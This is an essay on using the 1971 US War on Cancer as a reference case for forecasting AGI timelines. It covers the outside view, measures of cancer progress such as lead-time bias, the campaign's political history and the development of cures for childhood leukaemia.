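# The 1971 War on Cancer as a guide to how long AGI might take

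## Forecasting AGI from past projects, and why cancer is a hard example

The War on Cancer is the popular name for the campaign that began when US President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. The Act enlarged the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the US government's cancer research agency, and its budget. Almost 55 years later, doctors usually cure some cancers, such as childhood leukaemia, but others, such as pancreatic cancer, still kill most people who get them. The US death rate from all cancers together fell by 27 per cent between 1971 and 2019, though much faster for some cancers than for others. Havas, Yin and Adams (2022), in *The role of aging in cancer*, would not call that an unqualified success.

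The campaign also interests people who try to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. One way to estimate when AGI might arrive is to ask how long earlier ambitious research goals took. It is hard to say how long the War on Cancer took, though as a well-funded national campaign against a major disease it looks like an obvious case to include.

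### The outside view

*Beware the 'inside view'* describes how, in the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, who had himself guessed about two years, said that about 40 per cent of such teams never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

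Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named these two ways of guessing the inside view and the outside view. The two-year estimates came from the inside view, since the team looked at its own plan, the chapters still to write and the time the first two had taken. Fox took the outside view in his second answer, setting those details aside and looking at how a set of similar past cases had turned out. This set, called the reference class, gives a baseline prediction, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case at hand. For example, if you know only that a woman lives in New York City, you guess the average height of women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you guess higher.

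Kahneman calls it a fluke that the eight years fell inside Fox's range, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He argues that people inside a project cannot foresee the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that will slow it down, whereas the records of other projects already include such delays. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) traced over-optimistic forecasts to the habit of treating each problem as unique. But the method works, in Kahneman's words, only "if the reference class is properly chosen".

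Forecasters of advanced AI have tried both views. Ajeya Cotra took the inside view in 2020, estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution and when someone could afford that much. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), her median date was 2052, and she moved it earlier in 2022. Tom Davidson took the outside view in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He describes someone who has been isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and who learns each year only the number of researchers, the amount of computing power and that nobody has built AGI yet. To estimate the odds of AGI in the coming years, that person would have to rely on how long comparable efforts took. The reference class Davidson trusts most is ambitious but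 feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build.

Davidson looks to past projects, despite all the direct evidence about AI, because a forecaster who maps out the steps to AGI may be wrong about which steps there are. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that published his work, he wrote that AGI has no clear historical analogies and that his choices were highly subjective, but that using a few reference classes as well as one can beats using none. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, think historical analogies have limited value because AGI is unprecedented. They also found that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. Davidson's method deliberately leaves out the progress behind that shift, which is a bigger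 omission in 2026 than it was in 2021. He meant the result as a starting point for people to update, and it seems unsuitable for anything more.

The War on Cancer is also only one case, so it cannot supply a base rate by itself. It can belong to a reference class, and it can reveal problems in how people build such classes. Forecasters now use "outside view" for much looser reasoning than Kahneman had in mind, as LessWrong's *inside outside view* entry mentions, and they often apply the term to a comparison with one famous precedent.

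### What counts as AGI

Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions, some about tasks, some about economic effects, and one about AI that can automate AI research, and they describe AGI as a family of related concepts. The choice of definition can change a forecast a lot. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues note that even people who use the same definition and data reach very different dates.

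### Why "cancer" names many diseases

Cells in a healthy body divide when they receive a signal and die when they become old or damaged. Cancer develops when some cells escape those controls, multiply, invade the tissue around them and spread to other parts of the body. They escape because of changes to the genes that govern growth and division. Some of those changes are copying errors, some come from tobacco smoke or sunlight, and some are inherited. They usually build up slowly, which is partly why older people get cancer more often.

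Cancer can start almost anywhere in the body. The National Cancer Institute counts more than 100 types in *What Is Cancer?*, most of them named after the organ or tissue where they start. The differences between them affect treatment. Carcinomas, the most common kind, start in the cells that cover the body's inner and outer surfaces and often form a lump that a surgeon can try to remove. Leukaemias start in the blood-forming tissue of the bone marrow, where abnormal cells crowd out normal ones without forming a lump that a surgeon could remove.

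Even "lung cancer" and "breast cancer" are too broad as categories. *Understanding oncogenicity of cancer driver genes and mutations* (Porta‐Pardo, Valencia and Godzik, 2020) reports that studies of thousands of tumours have converged on a list of about 300 genes with mutations in at least one type of cancer. Doctors now sort patients partly by which of these genes has gone wrong. Some breast cancers depend on the gene *erbB2*, and patients with those tumours can take an antibody against its product, HER2. A subgroup of lung cancers has a mutation in a related gene, *erbB1*, and responds to the drug gefitinib. Many melanomas, a type of skin cancer, carry a particular mutation in the gene *BRAF* and can be treated with vemurafenib. The review *Precision Oncology* presents all three as successes of this kind of sorting, though each helped only some of the patients with one kind of cancer.

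Different cancers do overlap somewhat. The *BRAF* mutation turns up in several cancers besides melanoma, and the NCI notes that a few treatments work on any tumour with the right mutation, wherever it started. So a discovery about one cancer sometimes helps with another. But each patient's cancer has its own combination of genetic changes, and even cells within a single tumour can differ. Researchers have no single mechanism to fix, which makes "cure cancer" closer to a label for well over a hundred separate problems than to one problem.

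### Three ways to measure progress, and how one of them misleads

**Incidence** is the number of new cases per 100,000 people per year. It goes up both when more people develop a cancer and when doctors look harder for it.

The **age-standardised death rate** is the number of deaths per 100,000 people per year, adjusted so that an ageing population does not distort the trend. Statisticians multiply the death rate in each age group by that group's share of a fixed standard population, then add up the results. Among white American men, cancer deaths rose from 175,299 in 1975 to 255,040 in 2009 because there were more men and more of them were old. Weir, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality*, calculated that if this group had kept its 1975 size and age mix, the 2009 figure would have been 137,686, which means the risk of dying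 of cancer had dropped by about a fifth.

**Five-year relative survival** is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, divided by the share expected among similar people in the general population. If 60 per cent of patients are alive and 80 per cent of similar people would be, relative survival is 75 per cent. Patients have good reason to care about this number, and politicians like to quote it, but it has a serious flaw as a measure of progress over time. The following invented example shows the problem.

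Screening can raise five-year survival rates without anyone living longer, an effect epidemiologists call lead-time bias. Suppose ten patients with the same cancer are diagnosed when symptoms appear, and die 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 6, 7 and 9 years later. Three of them are alive after five years, so the survival rate is 30 per cent. If a screening test had found every tumour two years before symptoms appeared, and earlier treatment made no difference, the patients would have died on the same days. But the intervals from diagnosis to death would have been 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 8, 9 and 11 years, and the five-year survival rate would have been 60 per cent.

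The problem gets worse if the test also finds ten people whose tumours grow too slowly to ever cause trouble, because all ten will be alive five years later. Doctors call finding such tumours overdiagnosis.

| | Patients diagnosed | Alive after five years | Five-year survival | Deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from symptoms | 10 | 3 | 30% | 10 |
| Test finds tumours two years earlier | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 |
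| Test also finds ten harmless tumours | 20 | 16 | 80% | 10 |

Dividing by expected survival corrects for deaths from other causes, but not for the error here, which comes from when doctors start measuring survival and whom they count as patients.

Real statistics mislead in the same way. In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, then running for US president, compared an 82 per cent chance of surviving prostate cancer in the United States with 44 per cent in England and blamed socialised medicine. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* (Hoffrage and Koller, 2015) attributes the gap to American screening, and cites a study in which fewer than 10 per cent of physicians could correctly explain lead-time bias and overdiagnosis. *Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* (Oke, Brown and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of South Korea, where widespread ultrasound screening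 raised the incidence of thyroid cancer fifteenfold in a decade. The entire increase came from small tumours of a type that very rarely kills. Almost every patient survived five years, but Oke and colleagues found no evidence that the screening had helped anyone.

Survival figures are still reliable in a randomised trial of a treatment, where survival is timed from the same starting point in both groups. Earlier detection can also save lives, but survival figures don't show how many. The death rate is a safer guide for comparing 1971 with today, although it falls both when fewer people develop a cancer and when doctors cure more of them. Whether prevention counts as success depends on what one thinks the campaign was for.

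### Goals with a finish line and goals without one

Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane for 12 seconds near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. Admirers of Gustave Whitehead say he flew in 1901, and many Brazilians credit Alberto Santos-Dumont's flight of 1906 instead. But all of them agree roughly on what a powered flight is, and the rival dates span five years, so a forecaster building a reference class can use 1903.

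Fox could answer Kahneman's question about earlier textbook teams because each had either handed in a finished draft or given up. The War on Cancer has neither finished nor been abandoned. Its goal is diffuse, meaning it has many separate parts that people can reach at different times and by different means. A forecaster could use the date when one particular cancer became curable, record the whole campaign as unfinished after 55 years, or leave it out. These choices give very different impressions of how long ambitious research takes. Leaving out diffuse goals favors those with clear finish dates, which are the easiest to look up but may be a poor guide to other kinds.

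It remains unclear what date, if any, the War on Cancer supplies, and whether AGI is the same kind of goal. The Scientific American article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". If he is right, people forecasting AGI have the same difficulty as people trying to date the cure for cancer. If AGI turns out to be more of a single event, like the first flight, the cancer campaign may be a poor comparison however carefully anyone dates it.

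## What was promised in 1971

To decide when the War on Cancer succeeded or failed, a forecaster has to know what its promoters promised, and they promised different things in different places. A 1969 newspaper advertisement suggested that cancer could be conquered by 1976. Politicians spoke of a cure and a national crusade. A panel reporting to the Senate asked for money, a plan and a new agency. The Act that Nixon signed sets no deadline and does not contain the word "cure". Two people could agree about every death rate and still disagree about whether the campaign failed, if one judged it by the advertisement and the other by the Act.

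### Mary Lasker and the advertisement

*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) gives most of the credit for the campaign to Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist married to the advertising millionaire Albert Lasker. In 1943 she asked a leading American cancer charity how much it spent on research and learned that it spent nothing. The Laskers and their business friends won control of the charity, renamed it the American Cancer Society and raised far more money for it, on condition that a quarter went to research.

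Lasker then lobbied Congress by giving to election campaigns, finding doctors to testify and showing lawmakers how little the government spent on cancer compared with defence. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, the NCI's annual funding rose from $1.75 million in fiscal 1946 to $110 million in 1961. Her husband, Albert, died of cancer in 1952, and from the mid-1950s she pushed for research that would reach patients sooner. Her main scientific ally was Sidney Farber, a Boston doctor whose drugs had produced remissions in children with acute leukaemia in the late 1940s. Farber told Congress that laboratories already had compounds that might help patients, but that there were too few teams to test them. By 1957 the NCI was spending almost half its budget on screening chemicals for activity against cancer. Kenneth Endicott, the first director of the screening programme,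 predicted that "the complete cure" was "almost sure to follow".

By the late 1960s medical research funding had stopped growing quickly, Lasker's most powerful friends in Congress were gone, and she had little access to the new Republican president. She found a new approach in a 1968 book by Solomon Garb, a doctor in Denver, who wanted the United States to make curing cancer a national goal, as it had with putting a man into orbit. Garb thought the space programme had shown that money could buy scientific talent, that an agency reporting directly to the president had great advantages, and that a clear goal helped enormously. Lasker gave copies to her friends. In 1969 she, Garb, Farber and a few others formed the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer.

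On 9 December 1969 the committee ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* under the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". Luke Quinn, a retired air force colonel who lobbied for Lasker in Washington, wrote the text. He told readers that cancer had killed 318,000 Americans the year before and that leading researchers had no doubt they could find "the final answer". He quoted Farber's belief that "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and that the only things missing were the will, money and planning that had gone into the moon landing. He suggested 1976 as the target, asking, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?"

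The advertisement contains no forecast. The headline is about what Nixon could do, Farber gave no number of years, and Quinn put the date in a question. But a reader who saw "you can cure cancer", "so close" and "200th birthday" on the same page could easily have taken the advertisement to mean a cure by 1976.

### Where the 1976 date came from

Quinn also took the date to Congress. At his request, John Rooney, a New York congressman, introduced a resolution on 4 March 1970 to make the conquest of cancer a national goal. Rettig quotes it as calling for "a national crusade to be accomplished by 1976", which would mark 200 years of American independence. It also called on Congress to provide whatever money the crusade needed. The House unanimously adopted a slightly amended version on 15 July, and the Senate did the same on 28 August. This sort of concurrent resolution states the opinion of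 Congress and has no legal force.

On 25 March 1970, Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for health, proposed a panel of outside experts to recommend how to achieve cures for the major forms of cancer by 1976. When the panel first met, in June, he told its members that such cures would be a fitting tribute for the bicentennial.

The promoters chose 1976 because it was the bicentennial of American independence, and Rettig's history reports no calculation behind the date. The closest thing to a research estimate is Yarborough's recollection that, in testimony years earlier, cancer specialists had assured him that a billion dollars a year would bring an understanding of the cause and cure within a decade. Even by that estimate, spending a billion dollars a year from 1970 would have given a date of 1980, and the NCI's budget was then under $200 million.

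The unanimous votes for the resolution are poor evidence that informed people believed in it. Rettig found nobody in Congress, the NCI, the American Cancer Society or the new panel who called its language preposterous, and scientists outside these groups also kept quiet. His explanation is that all of them could benefit from the resolution without having to take responsibility for it. This is a serious problem for forecasters, because the people best placed to correct an optimistic date were often the ones it would help to fund.

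### The Panel of Consultants

The Senate created Yarborough's panel in April 1970. Half its members were doctors or scientists and half were lay people, and Lasker had the largest say in choosing them. Farber and Garb joined. So did several prominent Republican businessmen, whom Lasker and Laurance Rockefeller picked partly to make it harder for the Nixon administration to oppose the panel's conclusions. Benno Schmidt, managing partner of a New York investment firm, chaired the panel.

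The panel's report of 4 December 1970 was much more careful than the advertisement. It defined the mission as "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time" and warned that the difficulty "must not be underestimated". Its recommendations mention 1976 only as a budget year. The panel wanted spending to rise from about $230 million in fiscal 1971 to $400 million in 1972 and to between $800 million and $1 billion in 1976. It also asked for a comprehensive national plan and a National Cancer Authority, a new agency that would take over the NCI from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research organisation.

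The scientific half of the report was supposed to show that the moment was right. It listed 103 areas of promise, from 7 in epidemiology to 23 in immunology, and suggested that drug treatment for cancer stood where drug treatment for infections had stood in 1937, a few years before penicillin came into use. It also mentioned many gaps in knowledge and a need for more basic research. Joseph Burchenal, the panel member who supervised the writing, later called it "a good solid report, not a brilliant report". Many medical scientists thought no major advance was imminent, and Rettig concludes that the scientists on the panel could not show otherwise. Neither Congress nor the wider scientific community ever examined the scientific report closely.

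The panel's unanimity on a separate agency also deserves some caution. Only five members favoured the idea when they discussed it on 18 September. Schmidt and Lasker persuaded the others over the following weeks. The panel heard from the director of the NCI, who complained of red tape, but did not consult the leaders of the NIH or of the government department above it. In March 1971 Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate and the panel's best-known scientist, publicly withdrew his support for separation.

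### Nixon, Kennedy and the separate agency

In his State of the Union address on 22 January 1971, Nixon asked Congress for another $100 million for "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer". He gave no date for a cure, but said the time had come to direct at cancer "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" and took men to the moon.

Lobbying and electoral rivalry influenced Nixon more than scientific judgement did. Schmidt and other Republican members of the panel had lobbied the White House for weeks. Nixon's advisers also knew that Senator Edward Kennedy, a possible opponent in the 1972 election, was about to introduce a bill containing the panel's recommendations, and they did not want cancer to become his issue. When the White House asked NIH officials how they would spend an extra $50 million to $100 million on medical research, they had more or less settled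 on giving cancer $20 million. But Edward David, Nixon's science adviser, reported that leading molecular biologists and biochemists had told him cancer was the medical problem they would choose for a concerted effort.

Kennedy and the Republican senator Jacob Javits introduced their bill three days after the address, and the debate over the next eleven months was mostly about the new agency. Supporters complained that six layers of officials stood above the director of the NCI, which caused long delays and left nobody clearly in charge. Opponents, led by medical schools and societies of laboratory scientists, replied that cancer research drew on virology, immunology, genetics and other fields that the rest of the NIH supported. They also warned that advocates for every other disease would soon want their own agency, and the American Heart Association's medical director testified that his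 organisation would like one. James Shannon, a former director of the NIH, feared that "uncritical zealots" and "experts in advertising and public relations" would set research priorities.

In April 1971 Ann Landers, a widely syndicated advice columnist, joined the supporters. She asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not find a cure for cancer, and told her readers to write to their senators. By mid-May the Senate had received an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 letters. Republican senators who opposed the bill asked the White House for help, and on 11 May Nixon offered a compromise, a "Cancer Cure Program" inside the NIH with its own budget and a director who reported to him.

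The Senate passed a bill in July by 79 votes to 1. The House, which wanted cancer research to stay in the NCI, passed its own in November by 350 votes to 5 and got most of what it wanted in the final negotiations. At the signing on 23 December, Nixon said he hoped people would look back on the Act as the most significant thing his administration had done. Nixon (1971) wrote in *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* that the Act could mean "new hope and comfort in the years ahead" for millions of people. A guest at the ceremony recalled that the politicians smiled for the cameras and most of the scientists did not. Neither the Act nor the administration used the name "War on Cancer", according to *War on Cancer*, the Nixon Library's guide to its records.

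### What the Act commits the government to

*The National Cancer Act of 1971* had the modest purpose of enlarging the powers of the NCI and the NIH "in order to advance the national effort against cancer". Congress was equally guarded in its findings, which said that new scientific leads, if researchers pursued them energetically, "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment would be available. A programme that brought a better drug forward by a year would fit that wording.

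Most of the text concerns administration. The NCI's director had to:

- plan an expanded and coordinated research programme, and report on it every year with a plan for the next five
- set up an international data bank of cancer research
- run programmes with state health agencies on diagnosis, prevention and treatment
- arrange outside scientific review of research grants

The Act also allowed the director to set up fifteen new centres for clinical research and training. The director sent a budget straight to the president, and the officials in between could comment on it but not change it. On everything else the director still reported to the head of the NIH, so the panel's proposed independent agency was reduced to a separate route for the budget. The closest the Act comes to promising speed is its requirement that a three-member President's Cancer Panel meet at least twelve times a year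 and tell the president at once about any "delays or blockages in rapid execution".

Congress authorised $400 million for fiscal 1972, $500 million for 1973 and $600 million for 1974, plus $90 million over the three years for work with state agencies, a total of $1.59 billion. These amounts were only ceilings. Congress had to vote the actual money separately, and for fiscal 1972 it voted the NCI $337.5 million. The National Library of Medicine describes the spending that followed as hardly lavish and barely ahead of inflation in the 1970s, but Rettig wrote in 1977 that the government was financing cancer research on four times the earlier scale. Prices rose far less than fourfold in those six years, so if Rettig is right, spending grew substantially even after inflation.

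The most ambitious promises of 1971 had the least legal force. In the Act, Congress set no target for incidence, death rates or survival, and no criterion for declaring the programme complete.

| Where | What it held out | By when | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, December 1969 | Conquest of cancer | 1976, put as a question | None |
| Resolution by Congress, 1970 | Conquest of cancer | 1976 | Opinion of Congress |
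| Panel's report, December 1970 | Conquest of cancer, with a new agency, a plan and more money | "The earliest possible time" | Advice to the Senate |
| Nixon's State of the Union address, January 1971 | A campaign to find a cure | No date | Request for $100 million |
| National Cancer Act, December 1971 | A larger, better coordinated research programme | No date; funding limits for three years | Law |

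A forecaster who records "cure for cancer, promised for 1976, missed" is therefore relying on the advertisement and the resolution. A forecaster who relies on the Act has no missed deadline to record, but could never record a success either, because the government can run a research programme indefinitely. Neither approach gives a usable data point on how long projects take.

### The bomb and the moon as a reference class

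The promoters also took an outside view. They compared the war on cancer with earlier all-out American scientific efforts. The atom bomb had taken about three years and the moon landing eight. Garb had used the space programme as a precedent in his book. Yarborough, explaining why he wanted an independent agency, recalled that the country had beaten its wartime enemies to nuclear fission and then the Russians to the moon. The panel was more cautious, writing that when the government wanted to give a large scientific project top priority, it had "on occasion, with considerable success" handed it to an independent agency.

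Two cases make a small reference class, and the promoters had picked both because they succeeded. Fox's answer to Kahneman was useful because it included the textbook teams that gave up. The cancer campaigners had less glamorous precedents in their own field. Lasker had backed a federal programme on heart disease, cancer and stroke in 1965, and its results had disappointed her. A review that same year found that a substantial share of the contract work in the NCI's drug-screening programme was of lower scientific quality and poorly supervised. Congress had given the NCI about $2 billion between 1937 and 1970, yet the age-standardised death rate from cancer rose from 120 per 100,000 in 1940 to 130 in 1968, largely because of lung cancer in men. Five-year survival had improved from fewer than one patient in five in 1930 to one in three by the late 1950s, though survival figures are a poor guide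 to progress over time. An outside view based on cancer's own record would have predicted slow and uneven gains, with nothing to suggest a conquest within seven years.

Scientists at the time had a different objection to the comparison. They said that the bomb and the moon landing had applied physics people already understood, while nobody yet understood how cancer worked. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's cancer research institute, compared an all-out effort to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". John Cooper, who spoke for the medical schools at the Senate hearings in March 1971, made the same point about both projects. Even Nixon accepted it in a message to Congress in February, less than a month after the State of the Union address. He wrote that the challenge in space had been "technological", whereas most medical research still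 needed breakthroughs that money often could not force.

Robert Marston, the director of the NIH, made the most specific version of the objection. A senator asked him whether the country would have conquered cancer if it had spent as much on it over the previous ten years as it had on reaching the moon. Marston said "absolutely no", because "we would have put the money in the wrong areas". In his view, a bigger budget in 1961 would mainly have bought more work on ideas that researchers had since moved past. Marston had an interest in saying so, since he was defending the NIH against the separate agency. But his argument is better than the analogy with Newton, because it explains how a large and well-run programme could spend a decade without getting much closer.

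The dispute was older than the space programme. In 1945 a medical committee advising Vannevar Bush, who was planning American science after the war, described two ways to make progress. Researchers had developed malaria drugs through a coordinated attack on the disease, while penicillin had come out of fundamental research. The committee preferred fundamental research and declared that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive". Medicine's recent past supported both sides, so a forecast depended on which precedent the forecaster chose.

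Schmidt told the Senate that critics had misunderstood the comparison. The campaigners thought a cancer programme needed the same independence in management, planning and budgeting as the space agency, not that cancer was like rocketry. Kennedy added that an independent agency could still pursue many lines of research at once. These replies answer the charge that the campaigners were naive about biology, but they also remove the support for the campaign's date. If the moon landing is only a lesson in how to organise an agency, the eight years it took are no guide to how long cancer will take. Rettig notes that the promoters invoked the space programme only where it helped them.

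Farber had a stronger reply, which relied little on the moon comparison. He told the senators that doctors cured about a third of cancer patients and could cure half if every patient received the diagnosis and treatment already available in the best hospitals. That gain needed no new theory, so the objection about Newton's laws did not apply. He expected progress against one cancer at a time rather than a single cure. "One by one the diseases which we identify as cancer will yield," he said. His colleague James Holland added that researchers had developed 32 drugs with useful activity against cancer. The campaigners also argued on moral grounds that people were dying in large numbers and could not wait for biologists to finish understanding the cell.

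Farber's case justified spending more money in 1971, and it described cancer more accurately than the advertisement had, as a collection of diseases that would be cured at different times. It did not justify promising "conquest", because curing half of all patients would leave the other half uncured. He also didn't say which cancers would be cured first, and his only timetable was "vast inroads" in "a relatively short period of time". He may also have overestimated what good hospitals could do, since the improvement he promised relied partly on early diagnosis, which can raise survival rates without saving anyone.

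The scientists lost the argument over whether to launch a campaign, but they influenced the law. Cooper had testified that knowledge of cancer came from "broad advances across the full scope of the biomedical sciences". The same phrase appears in the Act's findings, a few lines above the reference to a "great opportunity". The Act also requires outside scientific review, which addressed another of their concerns. Rettig reports that many knowledgeable scientists privately doubted that the opportunity was real, but the opponents of Kennedy's bill focused on the new agency and did not challenge the claim.

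### Early warnings about the wait

Some officials did try to lower expectations, starting before the Act passed. In February 1971 David told an audience of medical school leaders that cancer was probably many diseases, that a single cure was unlikely and that results might not come for 10, 20 or even 50 years. Jesse Steinfeld, the Surgeon General, told the Senate in March that Americans should prepare for "a waiting period of unknown and possibly anguishing duration". Nixon repeated the phrase in May and urged people to put on "the armor of patience".

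But he did so while announcing a "Cancer Cure Program", and the promoters' language reached more people than the warnings. Hundreds of thousands of people had written to the Senate after reading a newspaper column that compared curing cancer to landing on the moon. According to the National Library of Medicine, the campaign's rhetoric raised hopes of imminent breakthroughs that it could not meet, which weakened Lasker's influence in Washington and added to growing public scepticism about medical research.

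## Childhood leukaemia, a cancer whose cure can roughly be dated

When Farber told the Senate in 1971 that cancers would yield one by one, acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) had already begun to. ALL, a cancer of immature white blood cells, is the most common childhood cancer. It leaves children short of healthy blood cells, which makes them pale, exhausted, quick to bleed and prone to serious infections. Of all the cancers in the 1971 campaign, it comes closest to having a date of cure, though the date depends on what share of children must survive for the disease to count as cured.

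### Farber's remissions

Until the late 1940s doctors could do almost nothing for children with leukaemia. The James Lind Library's *Observations of unprecedented remissions following novel treatment for acute leukemia in children* cites a review of more than 200 untreated cases, in which half the children died within 3.9 months of their first symptom. Of 150 adults and children with acute leukaemia at Memorial Hospital in New York between 1926 and 1947, 3 lived for a year and none lived longer than 14 months.

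Farber found his first useful drug after a failed experiment. Animal studies had suggested that folic acid, a vitamin, might shrink tumours, so he and his colleagues gave it to 90 patients with advanced cancers. It made the disease worse in those with leukaemia, and Farber reasoned that blocking folic acid might starve the leukaemia cells. Yellapragada SubbaRow's team at the American Cyanamid Company made several compounds that blocked it, including aminopterin, and on 16 December 1947 Farber's team began giving aminopterin to a critically ill eight-year-old boy. Four months later he was in remission, meaning that his symptoms had gone and doctors could find no leukaemia in his blood or marrow.

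Farber's team treated 16 children. Ten went into remission, two did not, and four died within a few months. The study had no control group, but almost nobody had seen remissions like these before, so chance or bias is a poor explanation for them. The remissions were temporary, however. After treating about 60 more children, Farber wrote in 1949 that no evidence "would justify use of the word 'cure'". Twenty years later, Lasker's advertisement quoted him as saying "so close to a cure".

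### Why one drug was not enough

By the late 1950s doctors had several drugs, including mercaptopurine, which interferes with how cells make DNA, and methotrexate, a safer relative of aminopterin. They usually gave one until it stopped working and then tried the next. *The effect of chemotherapy on acute leukemia in the human*, which covers 178 patients from 1953 to 1958, shows that this paused the disease without changing its course. Patients who responded to a drug lived much longer than those who didn't. But when the researchers subtracted the time each patient had spent responding, both groups died at about the same rate as patients before 1948.

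*Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment* gives the usual explanation, which is that the cells of one cancer differ genetically and a few happen to resist any given drug. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors multiply until the whole leukaemia is resistant.

A made-up example shows why combining drugs might help. Suppose a child has a trillion leukaemia cells and one in a million resists drug A. Drug A then leaves a million cells alive. If one in a million also resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only about one cell resists both. With a third such drug, the chance that even one cell resists all three is about one in a million. Real cancers are harder to treat, because one mutation can protect against several drugs and drugs barely reach some cells. But doctors had already used the same reasoning successfully against tuberculosis.

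In a controlled trial in the early 1960s, Emil Frei and his colleagues found that methotrexate and mercaptopurine together gave longer remissions than either drug alone, but every patient eventually relapsed and died. In 1962 Frei's colleague Emil Freireich proposed giving four drugs at once, a regimen called VAMP after the drugs' initials. The four had different side effects, so he expected that patients could take a full dose of each. "Everybody thought I was insane," he recalls in *Chapter 10* of Freireich and Brunet's oral history. Another colleague, Gerald Bodey, told MD Anderson Cancer Center that he had at first thought the plan immoral, because a child who relapsed would have no drug left to try. Some oncologists count VAMP's few long-term survivors as the first people cured of an advanced cancer with drugs.

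### Total Therapy

Donald Pinkel, who had worked for Farber in Boston, became the first director of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, which opened in 1962. Most specialists then aimed to give children with leukaemia a few more comfortable months, and Pinkel recalls in Smithsonian Magazine's *Childhood Leukemia Was Practically Untreatable Until Dr. Don Pinkel and St. Jude* that "cure" was "almost a forbidden word". Pinkel instead sought a cure through a series of trials he called Total Therapy.

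Each trial began with prednisone and vincristine to bring about remission. Then came a week of intensive treatment with other drugs, to kill as many of the remaining leukaemia cells as possible, followed by up to three years of treatment at lower doses. Most of the trials also added radiation to the brain and spine. *St. Jude Total Therapy studies from I to XVII* (Omar, Basiouny and colleagues, 2022) reports that 13 of 15 children in the first two studies went into remission, and two stayed there for more than six years. In the third, 24 of 26 went into remission and five became long-term survivors. Seven survivors out of 41 was a poor result by later standards, but Pinkel took it to mean that the disease did not have to kill every child.

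The fourth study enrolled 50 children from July 1965 to May 1967 and randomised 42 of them to full or half doses during the long last phase of treatment. The children's marrow stayed clear for a median of 33 months on full doses and 16 months on half doses. Four children on full doses died during treatment, and none on half doses did. Pinkel had left out the preventive radiation this time, and the leukaemia came back in the brain and spinal fluid in 15 of the 21 children on full doses and 20 of the 21 on half doses. Drugs in the bloodstream reach the brain poorly, so a few leukaemia cells could survive there however well the treatment worked elsewhere.

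Pinkel's team tackled this directly in Study V. Between December 1967 and July 1968 they enrolled 35 children who had received almost no earlier treatment. The children received the drug combination, radiation to the head at twice the dose used in the third study, and five injections of methotrexate into the spinal fluid. Thirty-two went into remission, although three of the 35 later died of infections. Aur, Simone and colleagues reported in *Central Nervous System Therapy and Combination Chemotherapy of Childhood Lymphocytic Leukemia* (1971) that 20 of the 30 children who completed the early phases had stayed in remission for 23 to 30 months. About half the children finished three years of treatment, stopped taking the drugs and did not relapse.

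A trial of 35 children with no control group can give only a rough cure rate. If half of them survived, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a third to two-thirds. But even a third was far above anything in the earlier studies. The next study tested the radiation properly by randomising children in remission to receive it at once or only if leukaemia appeared in the brain or spinal fluid. Leukaemia appeared there in about 4 per cent of the children irradiated at once and 55 per cent of the others.

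### From half to nine in ten

The obvious next step was to add more drugs. Study VIII treated 282 children between 1972 and 1975, and after remission the team randomised most of them to continue on one, two, three or four drugs. The third and fourth drugs made the treatment more toxic without clearly helping. "You can't assume that more drugs are better," Pinkel said, in remarks that the Cancer History Project has preserved. He wanted researchers to go back and study the biology of the disease, as the scientists who opposed the 1971 campaign would have advised.

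The timing of treatment helped more than the number of drugs. In West Berlin, Hansjörg Riehm gave children eight drugs over eight weeks, and his group later found that repeating much of that course some months into remission improved survival in high-risk patients. American researchers then based their own treatments on the German one. Doctors also learned which children needed less treatment, as they came to sort patients by age, white blood cell count and eventually sensitive tests for the few leukaemia cells left after the first weeks (Hayashi, Makimoto and Yuza, 2024, *Treatment of Pediatric Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia*). Better antibiotics and antifungal drugs meant that fewer children died of infections during treatment.

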